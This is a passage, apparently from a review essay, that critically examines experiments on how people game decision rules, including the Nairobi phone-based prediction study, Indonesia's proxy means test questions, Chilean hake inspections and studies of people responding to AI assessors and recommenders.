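All these gains are tiny compared with a payment of around $3. The average person can gain only about 5 cents by gaming the standard rule across its three features. Yet the model predicted that disclosing the rule would raise its typical error from $3.57 to $3.70, which requires people's gains to differ by roughly a dollar. So most of the predicted increase comes from a small number of people who are far better at gaming than the rest. Without these unexplained differences in ability, the model ranked the disclosed rules by error no better than a model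 with no gaming.

### Disclosing the rules

For the final test, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a characteristic for the app to predict, such as high income, marital status, technical skill or a high score on the reasoning test. They also randomised whether each participant's rule was standard or robust, and whether it was transparent or opaque.

People with an opaque rule were told only which characteristic the app was predicting and that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings. People with a transparent rule also saw the formula in plain words, including how many shillings were added or subtracted for every 10 calls or texts. They could move sliders to see how much they would earn for different amounts of phone use. Nobody received an opaque challenge about a characteristic after seeing the formula for it.

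Compared with control weeks, people who knew the income formula made 13.7 more calls (standard error 12.9) and sent 17.5 fewer texts (standard error 11.0). Both changes are in the direction the rule rewarded. The margins of error include the model's predictions of 1.3 more calls and 11 fewer texts, but they also include no change. People with the opaque version made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, but these estimates are just as imprecise.

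Across all the characteristics, about 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the rules were transparent. When the rules were opaque, only 38.5% did, and 21% were significantly in the wrong direction. It seems that people still tried to respond to the opaque rules but often guessed wrongly what the app rewarded.

The researchers compared the rules by calculating the gap between what each person received and what they should have received given their real income, test score or other characteristic. The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared gap) over all the characteristics.

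| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Transparent | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people knew the rule, the robust version's error was $0.51 (11%) lower (p = 0.021). The robust version was also slightly more accurate when the rule was opaque, but that difference is less certain (p = 0.089).

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. Replacing it with a disclosed robust rule raised the error by 9.3%, to $4.13. Both percentages are relative to the opaque standard rule, which is the relevant comparison for an organisation that has a secret standard rule and must now publish one. Compared with its own opaque version, the disclosed robust rule did about 11% worse. The standard errors of the 23% and 9.3% increases are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the true increases could be much larger or smaller.

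The model predicted the robust rule's error under disclosure well ($4.02 against an actual $4.13) but greatly overestimated the standard rule's ($7.78 against $4.64). Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, and that it may not need precise cost estimates.

A simpler approach would be to drop the features that are easiest to fake and run LASSO on the rest. The researchers simulated this for income. With disclosure, the error was $3.88 for ordinary LASSO, $3.60 for LASSO restricted to the half of the features that were harder to fake, and $3.59 for the robust rule. Nearly all of the improvement came from avoiding the easiest features. But for the reasoning test, the restricted rule did slightly worse than ordinary LASSO, because the features it dropped were the informative ones. The researchers also knew which half was harder to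 fake only because they had run the experiment.

### Weak signals and selected outcomes

Phone use was a weak predictor of the characteristics the app had to guess, explaining under 3% of the variation in income and in reasoning scores. The researchers attribute this to having observed a small, fairly similar group of users for a short time. For the reasoning test, the ideal payment was $10 for a person who scored above the median and nothing for anyone else. Paying everyone $5 would give an error of $5, while the best rules had an error of $4.97 in simulations without gaming.

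*Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), a summary from Columbia University's research centre CDEP, describes the trade-off between transparency and performance as small in this setting. That is fair if it means the extra error in dollars. But the phone data improve on a flat payment by only 3 cents, so even a small loss from gaming can cancel the rule's advantage. A lender whose data predict repayment much better has a larger advantage to lose, and the 9.3% and 23% may not apply there.

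The choice of characteristics probably made gaming look more harmful than it usually is. The researchers selected characteristics partly on whether the standard and robust rules differed enough to compare. They acknowledge that this favours rules that are sensitive to gaming, and the criterion was not in their preregistered plan. It makes sense for a stress test, since comparing nearly identical rules would reveal little, but the 23% is not an estimate for a typical rule.

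The comparison for income alone is inconclusive, so the case for the robust method depends on the pooled result. The disclosed robust rule had an error of $3.48, compared with $3.68 for the standard rule, but with only 74 and 90 person-weeks the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

The researchers also set all cross-effects between habits to zero, so in the model a reward for one habit never changes another. In the data, paying people for missed incoming calls seemed to make them send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. But only 5.5% of the cross-effects were significant at the 5% level, about as many as would be expected by chance if there were none, so the researchers could not have estimated most of them usefully. The simplification is still a problem in some cases, such as the robust income rule, which penalises both texts sent and evening texts. Skipping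 a text at 7 p.m. changes both features, but the model treats them as separate habits with separate costs.

Some participants had earlier received money for making calls, and this practice might have made them better at it by the time a complex rule rewarded calls. When the researchers kept only people who had never had a simple challenge on the habits in question, the robust rule still had a lower error under disclosure than the standard rule, at $4.11 against $4.68. But in this smaller group the standard rule's error was higher when opaque, at $5.12, than when transparent, which is the reverse of the main finding. The $5.12 has a standard error of $0.45, so the reversal may be noise, but this check supports the advantage of the robust rule much better than it supports the 23% cost of disclosure.

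### Dropouts and changes of plan

About 980 of the 1,557 participants were still active at the end of December 2019, and the analysis includes only weeks in which a person both opted in and uploaded their data. Staff reminded people by text and phoned those who had gone quiet. People opted in before they saw their challenge, so the offer couldn't affect that decision, but it could affect whether they uploaded. Someone who had seen from the sliders that they would earn the minimum had less reason to find a wifi connection on Tuesday evening than someone expecting 1,000 shillings. If many people who expected to earn little didn't upload, the analysis would have judged the disclosed rules on an unusually successful group of gamers.

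A power cut and a fault in the app kept many participants from uploading during the first two weeks of the final phase. The researchers extended the phase by four weeks, partly for this reason and partly because their budget had grown. A server failure disrupted the middle of one added week, so they excluded that week from the analysis. They also raised the maximum payment from 250 to 1,000 shillings partway through and combined two phases they had planned to keep separate.

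Some of the rules contained mistakes. Until the last week, the researchers' code used the wrong formula to combine the known and unexplained parts of people's gaming ability. After the study, they found that their cost estimates were not the best fit to the data. After recalculating everything, they found that the median robust rule they had used would achieve 90% of the improvement of the corrected one. These errors don't explain the pooled result, because they would more likely have weakened the robust rules than helped them.

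### Using the method on a rule already in use

The Nairobi researchers began with people who had no reason to manipulate their behaviour. A lender already using a credit score can't assume the same of its customers, who may have adapted to it. Björkegren and colleagues suggest a perturbation, which is a small deliberate change to a rule, made to see how behaviour shifts. If the current weight on calls is 0.6 cents and a random half of customers get 0.8, the gap between the two groups' average calls should be $0.2 / c$. With $c$ at 0.48, that is about 0.4 calls a week. The standard error on calls in the income challenge was 12.9, so a lender would need either a far larger experiment or a larger change to the weight.

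Loan applicants may also apply only once, so a lender can't compare the same person's paid and unpaid weeks. The researchers imitated this by keeping one randomly chosen paid week per participant and re-estimating the costs. Averaged over many repetitions, the results matched the full estimates almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9987, which shows that the method is right on average. But a lender would get only one draw, and single draws varied a lot. For example, the estimated effect of technical skill averaged 0.22 across draws, with a standard deviation of 0.98.

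### Asking people instead of paying them

Months of paid challenges are expensive, so a survey tested a cheap alternative by asking 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond. The respondents were 158 online workers, who earned $2 each plus 20 cents for every prediction within 25% of the experimental result, and 13 experts, who competed for a $50 prize. In a typical question, respondents read that people normally send 55 texts a week and predicted how many those people would send if they got 2 cents for each one.

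The researchers turned each answer into a cost by dividing the reward by the predicted change. A respondent who answers 65 expects 10 more texts, so a reward of 2 implies a cost of 2 / 10 = 0.2. The cost estimated from the experiment was 0.035, which implies about 57 more texts, roughly doubling the total.

Because a predicted change of zero would mean dividing by zero, the researchers replaced any predicted change below 0.001 with 0.001. Suppose 90 of 100 respondents expect 10 more texts and the other 10 expect no change. Each of the 90 predictions implies a cost of 0.2, each of the other 10 implies a cost of 2,000, and the average is about 200. If the 90 respondents all doubled their predictions, the average would hardly move. The survey's cost estimates therefore depend mostly on how many respondents expected no change.

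This may help explain why the survey answers were such a poor guide to how much harder one habit is to fake than another. Using the median answer would reduce the influence of people who expected no change, and might have made the survey look better.

The simulations that compared survey costs with measured ones, in which the survey recovered most of the gain for income, are also biased towards the measured costs. The researchers scored every rule with the model of behaviour they had fitted to the experiment, which treats the measured costs as correct. Nobody has tested a rule based on the survey's costs on real participants.

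The respondents did see problems that a smooth cost curve leaves out. One online worker pointed out that if a call costs 4 cents a minute and the study pays 2 cents a second, people could call a friend and leave the line open all day. Above a certain rate, people can profit by making calls just for the payment, so the response jumps.

Researchers could also work out some costs from market prices. Faking a text costs at least the price of sending it, unless the sender has spare texts in a bundle. Prices are easier to update than results from surveys or experiments. The costs from Nairobi reflect call and text prices there in 2019, and if an operator halves its call charges, a lender relying on the old figures will put too much weight on calls.

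## Randomising which facts count, and telling false reports from real change

The app in Nairobi recorded calls and texts itself, so participants could make pointless calls but couldn't report calls they hadn't made. Many decision rules depend instead on what people tell an official or write on a form. Suppose a lender asks applicants how much they have saved and announces that people with more savings will get larger loans, and the average reported figure rises. Some applicants may have made up a number, some may have borrowed money for a few days, and some may have started to save. The table shows what a researcher would see in each of these hypothetical cases.

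| What the applicant did | Savings on the form | Balance at the bank | Repayment of later loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up a higher figure | Higher | Same | Same |
| Borrowed from a brother for a few days | Higher | Higher | Same |
| Spent less and saved the difference | Higher | Higher | Better |

The lender's forms look the same in all three rows. A researcher with bank records can identify the people who lied, but also needs repayment records to tell borrowed money from real saving. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem. If only a random half of applicants hear about the rule, comparing the two halves gives the rule's effect on *reported* savings, whether applicants lied, borrowed or saved more.

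### A poverty census with randomised questions

Governments that can't observe people's incomes often use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how poor a household is from facts such as what its roof is made of and whether it owns a refrigerator. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests to allocate benefits.

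A proxy means test works like a tax on the possessions it counts. When England and Scotland taxed houses by their windows, owners boarded windows up. Households facing a proxy means test may hide a television under a tarp when the official arrives, which makes the test less accurate. More harmfully, they may go without a phone, a cow or a better toilet.

Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) studied both responses with the Indonesian government in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*. Between June and August 2015, officials went door to door to 25 million households, about 40% of the population, to collect the data that would decide who qualified for benefits such as cash transfers and health insurance. The researchers added two questions to the form. One asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms in the house, and the other about either active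 SIM cards or a modern toilet. They randomly assigned a version to each of Indonesia's 34 provinces. J-PAL's summary, *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies*, gives the number of provinces in each group.

| | SIM card question | Toilet question |
|---|---|---|
| **Television question** | 8 | 8 |
| **Rooms question** | 10 | 8 |

This layout, called cross-randomisation, lets the researchers use every province in two comparisons. To find the effect of asking about televisions, they compared the 16 provinces in the top row with the 18 in the bottom row. About half of each row also got the SIM card question, so it shouldn't distort the comparison. Every household answered the same number of questions, so any difference can't be due to the length of the form.

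The government never used the four new answers to choose beneficiaries, but households could not know this. The formula was secret, and officials had held meetings in every village to explain that the census would determine benefits. Of the 29 questions about assets in the 2011 census, 26 were repeated word for word in 2015, so a family could reasonably expect a new question to affect benefits and to be asked again. Leaving the answers out of the formula also protected the experiment, because using them would have sent money to different kinds of households in different provinces, and that money could have changed who owned a television.

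The outcomes came from three sources separate from the census. The national statistics office put all four questions into a household survey that reaches about 300,000 households a year and has no link to benefits. A market research firm supplied monthly sales of flat-screen televisions from retailers that cover 85 to 90% of the market. The telecommunications ministry supplied the number of active SIM cards, which it had collected from the phone companies. Only the survey relies on what households say.

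### Televisions reported and televisions sold

In March 2016, about six months after the census, 11% of households in the survey said they owned a flat-screen television. Where the census had asked about televisions, the share was 1.7 percentage points lower (standard error 0.5), a 15% reduction. An earlier version, *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (2018), reported a 16% reduction. By March 2017 the gap had shrunk to 0.4 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect on what people reported in either year.

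Households had more reason to hide a television than the other items. The researchers rebuilt the government's formula with the new questions included and calculated what a household would gain by lying about each one. Denying that they owned a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. A television is also easier to hide from a visiting official than a room or a toilet.

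Television sales did not fall. In the provinces with the television question, they were about 5% higher than expected, with a margin of error that includes zero. The survey covered all the televisions households reported owning, most of them bought before the census, while the sales data covered only new purchases. The researchers therefore calculated that sales would have had to drop by 61% to cut ownership by 15% within months. Their estimate ruled out a drop of more than about 4%. On the logarithmic scale they used, these drops are 0.95 and 0.04, so they concluded that at least 96% of the fall in reported televisions was a change in reporting.

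### How much the null result can bear

The sales data are weaker evidence than the 4% figure suggests. Contracts between the firm and its retailers prevented it from releasing figures by province, so the researchers had only monthly totals for the four groups in the table above. That gives 192 observations over 48 months, but they come from only two groups with the television question and two without. Anything else that changed sales in one group after mid-2015 would also affect the estimate.

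The results contain a sign of this problem. In two of the three statistical models, the *SIM card* question seemed to raise television sales by about 21%, an effect that was clearly statistically significant. It is hard to see why a question about SIM cards would lead anyone to buy a television. If the estimate for the television question had an upward error of the same size, that error could hide a 13% fall in sales, but not a 61% fall. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that most of the missing televisions were still in people's homes, but much weaker evidence that nobody put off buying one.

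The survey result is also less secure than it looks. The fall in reported televisions remains significant after correcting for testing four questions, but only when the analysis includes control variables that an algorithm picked from 1,388 candidates. The census covered only 40% of households, leaving out richer ones, while the survey covered everyone. If only households in the census changed their answers, the overall fall of 1.7 points would mean a fall of more than 4 points among them, though presumably fewer than 11% of them owned a flat-screen television to begin with. Either many families outside the census also hid their televisions, perhaps after hearing about the question from neighbours, or chance exaggerated the effect.

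For SIM cards, the phone companies' records do cover each province, but provinces differ so much that the 2016 estimate is compatible with anything from a 36% fall to a 19% rise. The researchers rely more on the survey, which rules out a fall of more than 3% in the number of SIM cards people reported that year. This is reasonable because households have a motive only to understate, so the reported number would fall whether they were hiding SIM cards or buying fewer. A steady number is therefore evidence against both. When the number falls, as it did for televisions, researchers need a second source to explain why.

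The experiment also could not measure the effect of the test as a whole, because it only added one question to a test that every province already faced. If the test led a family to put off buying a motorbike, it would do so in all 34 provinces, and the comparison would miss it. The new answers had no consequences, so no household saw a neighbour lose benefits over a television. Seeing that might have changed a household's behaviour more than a question on a form.

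Indonesia's formula was secret and used many features. People may respond more when a rule is simple or when they know it, as Camacho and Conover's study of Colombian poverty scores indicates. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may distort behaviour more, citing the charity GiveDirectly, which originally chose households by whether they had a thatched roof. Their result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a lender that publishes a three-feature score.

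### Fish vendors and covert shoppers

Indonesian shops had no reason to hide their television sales, but illegal sales have no independent record, so Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) created one in *Slippery Fish*. Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Vendors caught selling it lose the fish and pay a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The decision rule is the inspection. Its feature is what an inspector finds at the stall that day, and the decision is whether to fine the vendor.

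Fish vendors in Chile move between open-air markets in groups called circuits, which visit each market on fixed days of the week. In September 2015, the researchers and the national fisheries agency randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections. For 39 of them, inspectors were to come at the same time every week. For the other 44, the researchers varied the day at random. They also randomised whether a circuit got one or two visits a week. In a separate treatment that overlapped with the inspections, the agency sent out letters, flyers and posters asking consumers not to buy hake during the ban.

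To measure sales, the researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers, most of them women between 40 and 50, like the markets' usual customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls during the month without knowing which markets were due for inspections. They tried to buy hake, asking for it even if none was on display. The researchers never told the agency which vendors had offered it. A normal customer wouldn't ask how much hake a vendor had in stock, so the shoppers could record only whether a stall was willing to sell it.

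Vendors found two ways to avoid a fine. Some kept the hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine people for it. Many of these vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh.

The table shows the change in the share of stalls selling hake, in percentage points, relative to circuits with neither treatment. Standard errors are in brackets.

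| | Fresh hake on display | Any hake, including hidden or "frozen" |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | −17.8 (8.2) | −13.0 (8.9) |
| Consumer campaign only | −13.3 (6.6) | −13.1 (7.4) |

Inspections worked better than the campaign when measured by the fish on display. When hidden and "frozen" hake is also counted, the two are equally effective, and the effect of inspections is no longer statistically significant. Vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or freeze any fish, because they had no inspector to deceive.

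Two other sources would have been misleading. Inspectors recorded illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers found. In the researchers' survey of consumers about purchases during the ban, people in untreated areas reported buying hake 0.49 times on average. The campaign reduced reported purchases by 0.28 and inspections by only 0.11, although the shoppers had found that both made hake about equally hard to buy. The researchers suspect that people who had received the government's message understated their purchases, much as Indonesian households underreported their televisions.

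### What predictable inspections changed

Inspections on a predictable schedule reduced the share of stalls selling any hake by 6.0 points (standard error 8.3), and unpredictable ones reduced it by 19.2 points (standard error 9.4). The difference is significant (p = 0.036). The researchers suggest that vendors learned the schedule and sold their hake on other days. Over the month, sales shifted towards the weekdays that inspectors skipped, but this evidence is only suggestive because the agency chose which of a circuit's markets to visit instead of picking them at random.

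Unpredictable visits cost the agency about 10% more, because it had to keep staff on call, but they cost $4.51 per hake saved, compared with $13.11 for predictable visits. The researchers also argue that frequent inspections backfired because vendors learned the loopholes sooner. The estimated reduction was 7.0 points with two visits a week and 16.2 with one, but this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

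The agency didn't follow the plan closely. Only 69% of the circuits assigned to inspections had a recorded visit, while 22% of those assigned to none had one. This probably made inspections look less effective than they were. It doesn't explain the advantage of unpredictable schedules, since circuits on both schedules received similar numbers of visits, an average of about 2.7 when unpredictable and 2.4 when predictable.

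Another problem works in the opposite direction. Before inspections began, stalls in the circuits assigned to them were already 9 or 10 percentage points more likely to sell hake than stalls in the untreated circuits. This gap could be due to chance, but the estimates measure changes from that starting point, so an accidentally high start would exaggerate the effect of inspections.

Some vendors passed off fresh hake as frozen, which is a false report. Some moved sales from inspected days to uninspected ones, a real change that saves no fish. Others gave up hake for the month, as the government wanted. The shoppers could detect the false reports because they asked for hidden fish, and the shifted sales because their visits didn't follow the inspectors' timetable. They couldn't measure how many hake stayed in the sea. The closest evidence is a survey in which fishermen who supplied inspected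 circuits were 24 percentage points more likely to say they had earned less than in the previous September. Those earnings are self-reported and cover every kind of fish.

### Choosing an outcome the rule does not see

Both experiments pair a feature that the decision rule uses with an outcome that it doesn't use and that a real change would affect. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a formula in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*. Their example is Medicare Advantage, an American programme in which the government pays private insurers more for sicker patients. Insurers can raise their income by recording illnesses that patients don't have, and the paper cites an estimate of $50 billion in overpayments.

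The method relies on the fact that a false diagnosis changes a patient's record but not their body. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illness adds 4 days in hospital a year. In an insurer's records, patients with the diagnosis spend only 3 more days in hospital than similar patients without it. If a quarter of the diagnoses are false, the average is 0.75 × 4 = 3, which fits. In general,

$$\text{share of false reports} = \frac{\tau' - \tau}{\delta'}$$

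Here $\tau$ is the apparent effect of the illness in the insurer's records, 3 days in the example. The true effect is $\tau'$ among patients like those with the diagnosis and $\delta'$ among patients like those without it. Both are 4 days in the example, so the share is (4 − 3) / 4, or 25%. The analyst estimates $\tau'$ and $\delta'$ from records that nobody had a reason to falsify, such as those of patients whom the government insures directly.

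The calculation assumes that the illness has the same effect in both sets of records. If an insurer treats its patients so well that they need fewer days in hospital, good care will look like fraud in the calculation. It also assumes that the diagnosis itself doesn't affect the outcome, so visits to the doctor would be a bad choice of outcome if a false diagnosis led to extra check-ups.

The outcome should also respond strongly to a real change. If the illness added only 0.4 days in hospital instead of 4, an error of 0.1 days in measuring $\tau$ would move the estimated share of false reports by 25 percentage points instead of 2.5.

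Researchers running an experiment can plan for this before they assign anything. Banerjee and colleagues chose televisions and SIM cards for their main questions because they knew they could get independent records of both. But needing such records limits what an experiment can study. Indonesia has no sales register for rooms, and a family that decides against building a room may lose more than a family that decides against buying a television.

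An outcome also stays independent only while no decision depends on it. If Indonesia began allotting benefits according to shops' sales records, a family could ask a richer cousin to buy its television to keep the purchase off its own record. If the agency had used the Chilean shoppers' records to issue fines, those records would also have lost their value, because vendors would soon have become wary of strangers asking for hake.

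## Laboratory and online experiments on what people believe a rule rewards

People respond to the rule they think they face, which may differ from the rule in use. In Nairobi, participants who didn't know the formula often changed their phone habits in ways that cost them money. Mistaken beliefs also make responses harder to interpret. In the model of phone habits, someone who believes that each call earns $\hat{\beta}$ makes $\hat{\beta}/c$ extra calls, whatever the rule pays. Suppose a lender's rule adds 1 cent per call and the cost $c$ is 0.5. Borrowers who know the rule make 2 extra calls a week, while those who believe the reward is a quarter of a cent make half an extra call. A researcher who assumes the second group knows the rule will calculate that $c$ is 2, four times its true value, and the lender may then rely too heavily on calls.

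An information treatment randomises what people learn about a rule while keeping the rule itself the same. Organisations also have to decide what to tell people about automated decisions, because some laws require disclosure. Illinois, for example, requires employers to notify applicants if they use AI to analyse video interviews.

### Applicants who expect an AI assessor

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found, across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them. In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. A random half learned that an AI would assess their approach to an unspecified task, and the other half learned that a person would. Participants then rated how well statements such as "I would figure things out logically"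 described their approach.

The table shows some of the main comparisons. The last column gives d, the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. For the ranking tasks, d is an approximate conversion from the measure in the paper.

| Study | Participants | Task | AI assessor | Human assessor | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork pilot | 278 | Real application, self-rating from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
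| Study 1 | 513 | Imaginary application, analytical approach from 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
| Study 2 | 1,166 | Imaginary application, from 1 (thinking) to 7 (feeling) | 2.54 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Study 4 | 1,789 | Ranking of traits, lower is more analytical | 16 | 18 | 0.22 |
| Study 6 | 2,330, including a third group | Ranking of traits, lower is more analytical | 18 | 20 | 0.30 |

In the ranking task, participants ordered four analytical and four intuitive traits by how well the traits described them. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the result would decide whether they could join a research pool. The score is the sum of the analytical traits' ranks, so it runs from 10, with all four on top, to 26, with all four at the bottom. Going from 18 to 16 is equivalent to moving one analytical trait up past two intuitive ones. In Study 6, a third group learned that AI would handle the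 early stages and a person would make the final decision, as some employers announce. Their median was 19, between those of the other two groups.

The effect appears in every version but is modest, ranging from about 0.12 to 0.30 in the four ranking studies and from 0.22 to 0.72 in the studies in which people rated themselves.

The Upwork pilot, which used a real event-planning job on a freelancing site, is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers alternated batches of invitations between two postings instead of assigning them at random, and only 354 of the 1,861 people they invited applied. If the mention of AI discouraged some intuitive people from applying, the remaining applicants would look more analytical even if nobody had changed their self-description.

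### Testing the belief behind the effect

Goergen and colleagues propose that people think AI values analysis over intuition. In Study 1, participants rated how much the assessor emphasised analytical traits at 5.79 out of 7 for an AI and 4.19 for a person, a very large difference (d = 1.23). Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 0.30 of the 0.41-point rise in analytical self-description to this belief. But they didn't randomise the belief, and analytical people may assume that assessors favour people like themselves.

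The researchers therefore tried to change the belief in Studies 5a and 5b. In Study 5a, one group faced an algorithm but first wrote down why their expectations of it might be wrong. Their median score on the ranking task, where lower scores are more analytical, was 20, the same as for people with a human assessor. People who faced the algorithm without this exercise scored 18. In Study 5b, one group wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. They scored 21, which was less analytical than people with a human assessor, who scored 20.

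This is better evidence that beliefs drive the effect, but the writing tasks changed behaviour more than beliefs. In a pretest, the exercise from Study 5a closed only about half of the gap in beliefs between the AI and human groups, yet in the main study it closed the whole gap in rankings. The exercise from Study 5b made beliefs about the two assessors equal and moved the rankings past those of the human group. Writing about emotions may have reminded people of their own emotional side, whoever was assessing them. Giving the same exercise to people with a human assessor would have tested this.

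Many people also quit when they reached the writing task. In Study 5a, 196 people dropped out of the writing group, more than a fifth of those who started, compared with 27 and 28 in the other groups. People who won't write a paragraph for a survey may also rank their traits differently from those who will.

### The 27% figure

In the paper's Study 3, people rated themselves twice, at least four days apart, and some expected an AI to assess them one time and a person the other. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers considered a hypothetical employer who wants candidates with an average above 6 on the 7-point scale of analytical approach. With that cut-off, 27% of participants would pass under AI assessment but fail under human assessment. Other cut-offs produced similar patterns, but no employer used any of them.

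The 27% also counts only people who cross the line in one direction. The average score was 6.00 under AI assessment and 5.52 under human assessment. If scores follow bell curves with the averages and spreads in the paper, a rough calculation puts about 30% of people above the line only under AI assessment and about 12% only under human assessment. Some of these crossings are noise, because people answer differently on different days. By the same calculation, up to 18% could fail the first time and pass the second even if a human assessed them both times.

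An employer who hires the 50 highest scorers would see less change in who is hired than one who hires everyone above a cutoff. If every applicant's score rises by half a point, the same 50 people get the jobs. Who is hired can change only if some applicants' scores shift more than others', just as gaming in the Nairobi model does harm only because people differ in how easily they do it.

### Listeners who steer a recommender

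Unlike job applicants trying to impress an assessor, users of a music service want it to learn their tastes, but they may still send it misleading signals. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) quotes a listener who gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands.

Cen and colleagues built a music player to measure this behaviour. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, who each listened to two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random, so people's actions never affected what they heard next, and any systematic difference between groups had to come from the instructions.

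The researchers told a random half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they randomly assigned participants to hear that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, or nothing new.

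People who heard about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for people who heard about listening time. The ratio is about 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives it as 1.9. People who heard nothing new were about halfway between the two groups. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs (standard error 0.7) than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

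These differences could be demand effects, which arise when participants do what they think the researcher wants. Someone who hears that likes matter may click "like" because that seems to be the point of the study. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group rated fewer songs although its instructions never mentioned ratings. Expecting recommendations also made people use the pause and back buttons more, although no instructions mentioned those buttons.

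These arguments work well for the promise of recommendations, because each participant saw only one version and could hardly guess the other. They are weaker for the information about the algorithm, since people concentrating on listening time may forget the like button. The researchers also cite changes in how much listening time varied from song to song, but these were not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several outcomes.

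If people rate songs to improve their own recommendations, the information about likes should matter most to those who expect recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of this. People who expected nothing in return seemed to respond to the information just as strongly, perhaps because they were following habits from Spotify or wanted to help the researchers.

In a survey after the experiment, about 47% of participants described steering the recommendations on platforms they use. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. The estimate is unreliable because the share varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

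### Finding the best response to a known rule

Even people who know a rule may not work out their best response to it, although strategic classification assumes that they do. The school that set its threshold at 139 books, for instance, relied on qualified families to buy exactly enough books to reach it.

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested this assumption with 100 people. Participants saw a bar chart of the true weights of a rule that predicts college admission, and advised a family member how to divide 10 hours of preparation among its features. Each of the first four hours on a feature raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and any further hour by 1 point.

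Suppose, with invented weights, that the résumé counts for 75% and the cover letter for 25%. Each of the first four hours on the résumé adds 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 points to the total, and each of the next four adds 1.875. After that, an hour on the résumé adds 0.75, while an hour on the letter adds 1.25. So the best plan is 8 hours on the résumé and 2 on the letter, which adds 25 points, compared with 22.5 for 5 hours on each.

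The table shows how many participants found a best answer.

| Rule | Participants | Best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four features, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that people underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one. People may also like to spread their hours. An even split is a best answer when the weights are similar, so the good results in the top two rows don't show that participants understood the rule. With four unequal weights, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important feature, where every hour was wasted. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have done this because they didn't want to neglect any feature.

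Counting wrong answers also makes the mistakes look worse than they were. In the task with two unequal weights, participants gave the more important feature 2.1 hours too few on average. In the invented example, choosing 6 and 4 hours instead of 8 and 2 loses 1.25 of the 25 points. That loss may matter to an applicant just below the cutoff but hardly matters otherwise.

### Job seekers who learn that an algorithm matched them

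People may also choose whether to apply at all. Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, ran a field experiment on an American university's job platform. They emailed 4,534 students, recommending one of eight short-term jobs to each. A random third were told that an AI matching algorithm had selected them, a third were told that the employer had, and a third were told nothing about the source.

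Across all the groups, 8.2% of students clicked on the link to the job. Mentioning AI lowered the rate by 2.3 percentage points (standard error 1.0), while mentioning the employer made almost no difference. Bana and Boudreau describe this as a 28% fall, relative to the average over all three groups. Relative to students who read nothing about the source, the fall is about 26%.

Students may have lost interest because they dislike algorithms, or because they reasoned that an algorithm can invite thousands of people, which lowers their own chances. The email can't show which explanation is right. Interest fell by 4.8 points among students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and by 1.5 points among students in those fields. Bana and Boudreau take this as a sign of aversion among people who know less about algorithms, but the difference is not statistically significant.

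*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a later working paper that appears to report the same experiment with 4,562 job seekers, puts more emphasis on students' expectations about competition and match quality. The reason for the students' response affects how long it will last, because a dislike of AI may fade as people get used to it, while a belief that AI brings more competitors may not. A survey of students' beliefs would help separate the two explanations. Another approach is to measure people's taste for competition first, as Rau and Rilke (2026) did in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* before asking participants whether they would apply for a job under human, AI or mixed evaluation.

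The result also makes the Upwork pilot harder to interpret. If AI discourages less technical people from applying, a notice about AI changes both who applies and how applicants describe themselves, and an employer can't separate these effects by looking only at the applications.

### Stakes, truthfulness and time

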